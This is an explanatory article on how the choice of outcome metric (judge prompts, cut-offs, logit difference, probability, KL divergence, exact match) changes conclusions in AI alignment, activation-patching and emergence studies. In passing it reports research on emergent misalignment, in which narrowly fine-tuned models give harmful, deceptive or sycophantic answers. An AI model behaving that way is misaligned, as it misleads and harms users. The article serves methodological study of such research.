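# How the choice of outcome metric changes the conclusions of AI alignment experiments

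## What an outcome metric is and why choosing one matters

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A researcher trains or prompts a model, collects thousands of its outputs, and reduces them to a number, such as the model refusing 92% of harmful requests or giving harmful answers 20% of the time. The *outcome metric* is the rule that turns the outputs into that number, and the experiment's conclusion depends on it.

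Researchers usually care about a property broader than what they can measure directly, such as safety or honesty. This property is called the *construct*, and researchers use a metric as a proxy for it. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the metric measures the construct that researchers take it to measure. Researchers have long had doubts about this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on how to evaluate language technology, published between 1981 and 2024. Of these, 102 raised concerns about metrics, more than raised concerns about data, hypotheses or reporting.

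Most constructs can be measured with any of several defensible metrics, so the researcher has to choose among them. This choice is a *researcher degree of freedom*, meaning a decision in a study that the researcher could defensibly have made differently and that may affect the result.

### From answers to a percentage

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe their scoring in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on narrow bad material, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked it eight open questions, including one about how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers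 to each. They did this twice, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, the *logit*. A standard formula turns logits into *probabilities*: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The model then picks the next token at random. At temperature 1, the setting Dubiński and colleagues used, each token's chance of being picked is exactly its probability. The same question therefore yields different answers, and 100 of them give an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues compute their metric from the finished text, while some other experiments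 compute theirs directly from the logits or probabilities.

For the grading they used a *judge*, a language model or classifier that labels or scores another model's outputs. The judge was again GPT-4o. One prompt asked it how well an answer aligned with human values, from 0 to 100, with the option of replying that the answer was a refusal or stray code. A second prompt asked for a coherence score on the same scale, and a third asked whether the answer contained substantial code. The percentage then came out of four steps:

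1. Remove the answers that contain substantial code.
2. Remove the answers with a coherence score of 50 or less.
3. Remove the answers that have no numerical alignment score, such as refusals.
4. Of what remains, count the answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

When insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, 22.3% of answers given under the Python instruction were misaligned, averaged over the eight questions and three training runs. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even at 90% insecure code.

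Nearly every step could have been done differently, including the judge's prompt. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the cut-offs of 30 and 50 but uses a much shorter prompt with no option to label a refusal, so the judge gives a refusal a number like any other answer. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve prompts on one judge model, and the measured harmful-response rate of the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Differences in surface phrasing alone accounted for gaps of up to 20 points.

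Using a cut-off of 30 also requires deciding whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored identical answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data and got a misalignment rate of 26.87% when 30 didn't count and 42.00% when it did. The gap is this large because judges tend to give round-number scores. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about ten values, so many answers can score exactly 30. One solution is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 20, the answer receives 26. With this method, the legal model's rate was 32.71% under either rule.

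A misbehavior rate also depends on which answers are included in the total. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals when refusing is the safe response, as with requests for dangerous content, and drops them when the answer needs checking against a known fact. Both rules make sense, but they can rank the same two models in opposite order. Suppose each model gives 100 answers. Model A refuses 50 times and misbehaves 10 times, while model B never refuses and misbehaves 15 times. A looks safer when refusals are included, at 10% against 15%, but dropping them raises A's rate to 10 out of 50, or 20%, which makes B look safer.

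Averaging across questions can hide different patterns on individual ones. In the experiment of Dubiński and colleagues, the average rate under the Python instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, however, the rate peaked partway and then fell, and extra training runs showed that the fall was not noise. Choices like these quickly multiply the number of possible analyses. *Preregistration*, a textbook chapter on research methods, gives the example of five decisions with five justifiable options each, which make 3,125 ways to analyse one data set.

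### Flexibility without dishonesty

Psychologists have shown how much damage this freedom can do. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) describes a real experiment in which students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040), which means that if the song had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only 4% of the time. Songs do not change birthdays, so this was a false positive. Everything in the paper's first, short report of the experiment was true, but the paper then gives the details that report left out. The researchers had played a third song to some students, collected about ten other measures, and looked at the results after every ten or so participants before deciding whether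 to go on. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p rose to 0.33.

This is what they mean by undisclosed flexibility. They attribute it to honest uncertainty about which analysis is best and the wish to find a result, and explicitly not to "malicious intent". People who face an ambiguous choice tend to convince themselves that the option that gives the result they want is the right one.

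The basic arithmetic is short. Suppose a training method has no effect at all, and a researcher scores the experiment with *k* metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. Each metric correctly shows nothing with probability 0.95. If the metrics are independent, all of them show nothing with probability 0.95^*k*, so the chance that at least one shows an effect is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

That is about 23% for five metrics and 40% for ten.

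Metrics computed on the same outputs are rarely independent, and correlation between them lowers the chance of at least one false positive. An odd batch of answers that produces a false positive on one metric will tend to produce one on a similar metric too, so the extra metric adds less risk. If two metrics always agree, the chance stays at 5%. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with two measures correlated at 0.5 who also tests their average, and found a false-positive rate of 9.5%, where three independent tests would give 14.3%. In an alignment experiment, two nearby cut-offs on one judge's scores will probably correlate closely, and a refusal rate and an honesty score much less. But researchers rarely choose only the metric. When the simulated researcher could also extend the sample, control for an extra variable and drop a condition, the rate reached 60.7%.

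Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem remains even when a researcher computes a single test, if different data would have led to a different test. For example, a researcher studying whether a training method makes a model safer might find that many of the trained model's answers are refusals. Dropping them seems right, because a refusal reveals little about the model's values. If most of the refusals had come from the untrained model, keeping them might have seemed just as right, because a refusal does no harm. The researcher computes one number and has a good reason for it, so, as Gelman and Loken put it, "whatever route you take seems predetermined." But the 5% error rate applies only if the researcher would have used the same rule on any data that chance could have produced, and here the rule depended on the data.

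Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for researchers who argue that analysis should follow the data, but point out that these researchers can no longer use the p-value as evidence. They add that forking paths matter most when effects are small and measurement is noisy, and much less when differences and samples are large. The gap between 0.4% and 22.3% in the Python experiment, with the same scoring on both sides, looks large enough to be safe from this worry, but a gap of two or three points would not be.

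### What a different metric can do to a finding

At its mildest, a change of metric alters only the size of the measured effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in emergent misalignment and checks it by moving the judge's cut-off from 20 to 40 on the same scores, across 75 training runs. The average fall grew about fourfold, from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but its direction held in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, so the conclusion that misalignment falls is secure.

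Changing the metric can also change which of two systems ranks higher, which is called a *ranking reversal*. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured the results with both the usual single misalignment rate and the average change across eight separately scored behaviours, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two measures ranked 21% of the pairs of datasets in opposite order. For instance, training on sycophantic answers changed behaviour more than twice as much on average as training on incorrect financial advice, but produced a slightly lower misalignment rate, 0.17 against 0.18. Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design, since the two measures use different questions and only one of them subtracts the original model's behaviour. The measures still largely agree, with a rank correlation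 of 0.84 over all 104 combinations of model and dataset.

A change of metric undermines a conclusion most when it makes the effect disappear or change sign. Nadaf compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material, which should do less harm. One metric was a log-probability margin, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the model is to produce a ready-made misaligned answer than an aligned one. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code moved this margin further towards the misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version did. Judging the models' answers after training did not show the same contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching version, so any difference was in the opposite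 direction. However, the comparison used a single 14-billion-parameter model and took the two measurements at different points in training, so the choice of metric may not fully explain the discrepancy.

Many findings stay the same when the metric changes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, recomputed every result that involved one of its benchmarks under four different metrics. All the conclusions that the audit relied on held, but one exploratory result did not.

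### Noise, or a different construct

If two metrics disagree on a limited sample but would agree given an unlimited supply of answers, the cause is noise. Both measure the same construct imprecisely, and more data reduces the error. For a model that misbehaves 20% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is 4 percentage points with 100 independent answers and 0.4 points with 10,000. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so they are not independent, and new questions help more than further answers to the existing ones.

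If the disagreement would persist, the metrics are measuring different things, perhaps each of them very accurately. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single misalignment rates. On the behaviour where the two models in each pair differed most, the median difference was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce by chance. Two models with the same headline rate can thus differ substantially in how often they deceive, for example, and a larger sample would not remove the difference. Neither number is wrong, and the researcher has to state which property the conclusion is about. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, list the two situations as separate researcher degrees of freedom, one for choosing among measures of the same construct and another for making a different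 construct the primary outcome.

Collecting more data also doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors, although they look like imprecision. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge caught 85% of the answers that human raters labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. That is a good judge, but it still misses roughly one misaligned answer in seven, whatever the sample size. More answers would not settle the dispute over a score of exactly 30 either.

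### Why readers do not see the choice

A published experiment normally describes one metric and gives the results on it. Readers cannot tell whether another metric was available, or what it would have shown. Dubiński and colleagues print their judge prompts, cut-offs and order of filtering in full, so another team could rescore the answers by a different rule. But even a complete description of the published analysis does not reveal whether others were tried and abandoned. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes that many such choices "leave no visible trace in published work", and that trying another set-up takes seconds and costs pennies, while a new round of human participants costs far more. Preregistration and specification curves are two attempts to supply the missing information. Preregistration is a dated public record of metrics and analyses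 made before the data exist, and a specification curve plots a result under every analysis in a stated set.

Sometimes nobody notices that a metric was chosen. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested Agent Laboratory, an AI system that plans and carries out research projects, on a task with two accuracy metrics. In all 20 runs with a particular metric listed first, the system used that metric alone as its primary measure. It made this choice while planning, before it had any results, so it was following the order of the list rather than picking the metric with the better score. A results table that reports only one metric doesn't show which of these happened.

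## The mathematics of disagreement between logit difference, probability and KL divergence

In experiments on a model's internals, the model outputs one logit for each possible next token, and each metric is a short formula applied to those logits, with no judge scoring the output. We can therefore use simple arithmetic to work out when two metrics must agree and when they can contradict each other.

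### How activation patching works

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour. A language model is a stack of layers containing smaller components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word of the prompt to another. Whenever the model runs, each component outputs a list of numbers, its *activation*. Patching replaces one activation with its value from a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. One of their test cases asks the model who receives something:

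1. Clean run: give the model a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the answer becomes "John", and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

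If the output moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information that separates the two prompts. The size of the move is the *patching effect*. The third run is repeated for every component to find the important ones, and the metric determines which components appear most important.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the behaviour depends on two components working together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one destroys it.

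### Five ways to score a patch

In these formulas "Mary" is the correct answer to the clean prompt, "John" is the chosen wrong answer, and logarithms are natural.

- Probability: P(Mary) in the patched run minus P(Mary) in the corrupted run.
- Log probability: the same subtraction, with log P(Mary).
- Logit difference: let LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). The raw effect is LD(patched) − LD(corrupted). Researchers usually divide this by LD(clean) − LD(corrupted), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.
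- KL divergence: for any run, KL(clean ‖ run) is the sum, over every token *t*, of P(*t*) in the clean run × log[P(*t*) in the clean run / P(*t*) in that run]. It is zero when the two outputs are identical. The effect is KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched), which is positive if the patch brings the output closer to the clean one.
- Accuracy: score a run 1 if "Mary" has the highest logit and 0 otherwise, then subtract the corrupted score from the patched score and average over prompts.

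Normalised logit difference is the standard choice, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the same formula outside language, to a model that predicts a property of elliptic curves. Normalising also requires choosing how to combine results across prompts. Suppose a patch recovers 3 logits out of a gap of 6 on one prompt, and 0.5 out of 0.5 on another. Averaging the two ratios gives 75% recovery, but dividing the total recovered by the total gap gives 54%.

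Logit difference sometimes appears under another name. Within a single run, the probabilities of all tokens share the same denominator, so log P(Mary) − log P(John) equals the logit difference. The "log odds-ratio" in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is therefore a change in logit difference. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same name for a modified score that compares one token across two prompts. The denominators differ between prompts and no longer cancel, so the modified score behaves like log probability.

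### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: Mary, John and "other". The clean run gives them logits of (5, 2, 4) and the corrupted run gives (2, 5, 4). P(Mary) is then 0.705 in the clean run and 0.035 in the corrupted run, while "other" has a probability of 0.26 in both. Four patches change the corrupted logits in different ways:

| Patch | Logits after patching | P(Mary) | log P(Mary) | Logit difference (normalised) | KL | Accuracy |
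|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both names up 2 | (4, 7, 4) | +0.010 | +0.25 | 0 (0) | −0.26 | 0 |
| B: Mary down 2 | (0, 5, 4) | −0.030 | −1.97 | −2 (−0.33) | −1.38 | 0 |
| C: Mary up 2 | (4, 5, 4) | +0.177 | +1.80 | +2 (+0.33) | +1.21 | 0 |
| D: John down 3 | (2, 2, 4) | +0.071 | +1.11 | +3 (+0.50) | +1.00 | 0 |

Patch A is slightly helpful as measured by probability, has no effect on logit difference, and is harmful as measured by KL divergence. It raises the logits of both names by the same amount, so the logit difference stays the same. This takes probability away from "other", and Mary gets a small share of it. The KL score falls below zero because "other" had exactly the right probability before the patch and now has far too little (0.045 instead of 0.26). That error outweighs Mary's small gain.

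The right metric depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head that boosts all names. A researcher studying how the model chooses between two names should ignore this head, and logit difference excludes its effect automatically. But the head may be the most important part of why the model produces a name at all, and logit difference will not detect it.

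Patches B and C change Mary's logit, and therefore the logit difference, by equal and opposite amounts, but C raises her probability by almost six times as much as B lowers it. Her probability started at 0.035, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A researcher using probability to look for components that hurt performance could easily overlook B. Patching in the other direction would leave more room for a decrease, since P(Mary) would start at 0.705.

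Applying the change in C a second time gives logits of (6, 5, 4). The logit difference again increases by 2, but the probability increases by 0.453, compared with 0.177 the first time. Accuracy rises from 0 to 1, although the first application left it unchanged. If two components each added 2 logits, measuring accuracy would therefore attribute the whole effect to whichever came second. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete metrics can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happened to cross the threshold.

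Logit difference ranks patch D first, with half of the clean behaviour restored, while probability, log probability and KL all rank patch C first. D leaves Mary's logit unchanged and only lowers John's, and the model now gives "other" a probability of 0.79. Logit difference misses this because it ignores every token except the two in the formula. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They advise checking the two answers separately.

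### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

B and C gave such different results on the probability metric because its slope depends on the starting probability. If only Mary's logit changes, and by a small amount, her probability P changes by P(1 − P) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only 0.034 at the corrupted run's starting point and 0.01 when P is 0.99. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

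Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly this limits real interventions. They pushed the activations of four language models in chosen directions and tracked which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. Random directions produced much the same pattern, so the context was probably responsible rather than the direction. A component can also look weak under probability in patching only because the token it promotes was unlikely on that prompt.

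Log probability solves the problem only when the token is unlikely. Its slope is 1 − P, which appears in the derivation of a neuron-ranking score in *ACE* (2025). For an unlikely token, the slope stays close to 1, so log probability has no floor, and patch B registers as a loss of 1.97. Near certainty, the slope approaches zero, and log probability flattens out just as probability does.

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a token's probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability increases by less than one percentage point and the log probability by only 0.01, yet the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. The paper uses *log-odds* instead, log[P / (1 − P)], which rise by the same 9.22, from 4.60 to 13.82.

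The match is exact because the odds of a token are *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the other tokens' logits. Adding *c* to the token's logit multiplies the odds by *e*^*c*, which adds *c* to the log-odds. In the worked example, patches B and C score exactly −2 and +2. But log-odds compare Mary with every other token, not just with John, so patch A scores +0.26 rather than 0. Using log-odds removes the floor and the ceiling, but researchers still have to choose which tokens to compare the answer with.

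### Logit difference or KL divergence

Researchers who know these properties still disagree about which metric to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, because the extra calculation takes little compute, but when the metrics conflict they trust logit difference most. Their main reason is that components add their outputs into a running total, from which the model computes its logits. A component can therefore add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the other components' outputs. This additivity is only approximate, because the model rescales the total before computing the logits and later components' outputs can depend on earlier ones.

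In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer KL divergence. Their algorithm removes connections from a model and checks whether the rest still behaves like the original. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it can never fall below zero, so a reduced model cannot score better than the original. A reduced model can, however, exceed the original's logit difference. In one run, logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as connections were removed, compared with 3.55 for a known circuit, a subset of components said to produce the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, but it worked poorly on one of their tasks, and they caution against general conclusions.

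The drawback of KL is that it counts every change to the output, including changes unrelated to the task. For small interventions, the KL divergence between the output before and after is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Shafran and Geva found that this approximation closely tracked the measured values. Reversing the sign of every logit change leaves the variance the same, so this use of KL measures the size of a change but not its direction. The patching formula recovers a direction by comparing both runs with the clean one, but the output can still get closer to the clean run's by matching it better on irrelevant tokens.

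Logit difference and KL divergence differ partly in purpose. Logit difference suits finding the components that affect which of two named answers a model favors, while KL is better suited to testing whether a reduced model reproduces the whole output.

### Sequences and sudden jumps

Metrics can also disagree on the many tasks that require several correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each of *L* tokens right with probability *p*, independently, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a ten-token answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of errors falls steadily from 5 to 3 to 1. The exact-match score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 34.9%, which looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden improvement.

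In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument against the then-popular claim that large language models show *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly at a size nobody could predict. The claim mattered for safety because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers to arithmetic problems from OpenAI's GPT-3 model family in two ways. With exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as model size increased. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, so part of the apparent jump came from tests too small to detect rare successes.

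Schaeffer and colleagues examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The *p*^*L* argument doesn't apply to a single multiple-choice answer, but a threshold has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score grows smoothly with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a cut-off, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one model family's multiple-choice answers using the Brier score, the squared error of its probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

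Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that *p*^*L* is an approximation, because real tokens are not independent, and they explicitly do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

Later work found cases of emergence that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed three models through training and plotted their exam performance against *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct option, a continuous metric, showed the same turning point. The Brier score also began to improve more clearly there. It had already been falling, but a model can lower its Brier score without knowing more answers, by guessing less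 confidently. This flat stretch followed by a gradual climb supports the claim that some abilities are hard to predict by extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence that they appear all at once.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested for sudden change by training models on addition repeatedly from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, even under a metric with no threshold, the largest loss on any token in the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training.

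The test for emergence also depends on a metric. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the overall improvement by the typical change in performance from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four successive models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, too low to count as emergent, despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%.

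*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. A continuous metric cannot settle this alone. In *grokking*, where a small model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, the loss on new examples is a continuous metric, yet it drops sharply after a long plateau. Measurements inside the model show the general solution forming gradually throughout that plateau.

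A jump in a score can matter even if it comes from exact-match scoring. If a harmful task needs 20 correct steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 12% to 82%. The per-step rate is better for forecasting that change, but the chance of completion is closer to the actual risk.

### When the metrics have to agree

If a patch changes only the correct answer's logit on a single prompt, then probability, log probability, log-odds and logit difference all move in the same direction, though by different amounts. They also rank any set of such patches in the same order. KL divergence from the clean output falls as the answer's probability rises towards its clean value, and increases if the probability rises further. Accuracy never moves in the opposite direction to the first four metrics, but often doesn't change.

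Averaging over prompts can break this agreement. Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.7% on one prompt and 50% on another. One patch adds 4 to the answer's logit on the first prompt only, and a second patch adds 2 on the second prompt only. The first patch has the larger average effect on logit difference (2 compared with 1), but the second has the larger average effect on probability (19 percentage points compared with 13).

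Algebra can therefore prove that metrics can disagree, and under what conditions, but not how often they do. That depends on how real components change the logits, and the patches in the worked example were chosen to make the metrics disagree. Metrics also agree in some real experiments. *Weight Patching* (2026) mapped the important components of Llama-3.1-8B on one task, using KL divergence and then a measure of similarity between internal activations, and the two maps looked nearly identical. This was a visual comparison on a single task, so it is little evidence of how often metrics agree in general. Only repeated experiments like those of Zhang and Nanda can estimate that rate.

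## Patching experiments repeated with a different metric

Researchers can compare metrics by running a patching experiment once and scoring its outputs in several ways. The model, prompts and patches stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the metric. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda made what they believed was the first systematic comparison of this kind. They used small models, mostly versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and none had more than about 6 billion parameters.

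### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

One of their tests examined where a model retrieves facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", GPT-2 XL should answer "Paris". Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that the model retrieves such facts in the MLPs of its middle layers, which process each token position separately, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Eiffel Tower").

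Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts with the same length but different answers, such as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They corrupted the subject by either swapping in the other subject or adding random noise to its token embeddings. They then restored the clean MLP outputs at each token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

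With the subject swapped, this ratio was 4.33 under probability but only 1.22 under logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference, so which position mattered more depended on the metric. A researcher using probability would conclude that recall is concentrated at the last subject token, while one using logit difference would see an effect spread across the subject. Probability also gave more weight to the last token when other numbers of adjacent layers were patched, and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

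Much of the gap probably arises because small changes in logits barely change a probability that is already near zero. An effect that is moderately concentrated when measured in logits therefore looks sharply concentrated when measured in probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment, on an Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium. The correct answer's rank jumps at about layer 15 and barely responds to other changes. The answer's probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone looking for a single decisive layer could pick layer 15 or layer 17, depending on the metric.

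### A negative head that probability hides

Zhang and Nanda also returned to the task of predicting "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes two *negative heads*, 10.7 and 11.10, which are attention heads that make the right answer less likely. The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

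Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and patched each head in turn over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Both negative heads passed this test when the metric was logit difference or KL divergence, but only head 10.7 passed when it was probability.

With probability as the metric, the average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head had to score below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027 to be detected. The right answer's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could score below about −0.03, and a negative head had to remove about nine-tenths of that probability to be detected. Head 11.10 removed almost three-quarters of it, scoring −0.022, and was not detected.

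The result depended on the cut-off as well as the metric. At 1.5 standard deviations, the threshold would be about −0.02, and head 11.10 would pass it. At 2.5, the threshold would be about −0.035, which no patch could reach, so scoring by probability could never detect a negative head.

Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation by changing the right answer's starting probability. When they added noise instead of swapping the name, that probability was 0.13, and using probability as the metric detected both negative heads. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, it was only 0.0005, and using probability detected neither head, although using logit difference still detected both.

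KL divergence has no such floor because it depends on log probabilities, but it also failed in one version of the experiment. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names and left the third unchanged, both negative heads passed under logit difference and neither passed under KL. A floor cannot explain this failure, so KL's advantage over probability in the main experiment may not carry over to other prompts.

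### How much the lists of heads differ

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on two more tasks. In one, a four-layer model completes a Python docstring (the text that documents a function) with the name of the next argument. In the other, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The table shows how many heads passed the two-standard-deviation test when Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing tokens. For the docstring task, a head counts once for each position at which it passed.

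| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, third name replaced | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Names, first two names replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Python docstring | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Later year | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In all four cases, every head that passed under probability also passed under the other two metrics. On the docstring task, the two heads common to all three lists usually had the largest effects. The metrics differed only in which other heads passed, so a researcher who wanted just the most important heads could have used any of them.

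Corrupting the prompts with noise produced less orderly results. On the year task, head 6.1 counted as harmful under logit difference but helpful under probability and KL. On the name task, head 0.10 counted as harmful under probability and KL, although it appears to help in the hand-traced circuit. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model's activations outside the range it was trained on, and they recommend replacing tokens instead where possible.

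The result was more extreme for simple arithmetic problems in GPT-J. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had scored patches on this task partly by the relative change in the right answer's probability, which is the increase divided by the probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peak they had found in a few layers, but traced it to this division. An increase of one percentage point gives a relative change of 10 if the probability starts at 0.001, but only 0.1 if it starts at 0.1. The corrupted run replaces the numbers in the prompt, which leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, so dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers.

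### Why the comparison cannot pick a winner

Changing only the metric shows how much the result depends on it. Deciding which result is correct requires independent knowledge of how the model works. Zhang and Nanda could call the detection of head 11.10 a success because an earlier study had identified it by other means.

Patching can miss important components even when the metrics agree. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the third name, patching missed heads 9.6 and 10.0 under all three metrics, although these heads copy the right name to the output and are central to the hand-traced circuit. When they replaced the first two names instead, patching detected both heads under logit difference and KL. The choice of which words to corrupt mattered more here than the choice of metric.

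Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, compared a continuous metric with an all-or-nothing one on the same name task. They patched a single *direction* within a component, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers in its activation. They were looking for a direction that carries the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". They scored each patch in two ways:

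- Fractional logit difference decrease: the share of Mary's original lead over John that the patch removes. At 100% the two names are level.
- Interchange accuracy: the share of patched runs in which the model answers "John".

A direction in one MLP layer scored 46.7% on the fractional decrease but only 4.2% on interchange accuracy. Mary's average lead is about 3.5 logits, so removing less than half of it usually leaves Mary ahead, though three components like this one would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional decrease because all-or-nothing metrics such as interchange accuracy miss partial contributions.

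They report both scores for eleven patches, and both rank the patches in the same order, apart from a three-way tie at zero on interchange accuracy. The choice of metric affects only whether the MLP direction appears to have a large effect. But an average can also mislead about how many answers changed. Another direction had an average fractional decrease of 111.5%, which suggests that John usually overtook Mary, yet the model answered "John" in only 45.1% of runs.

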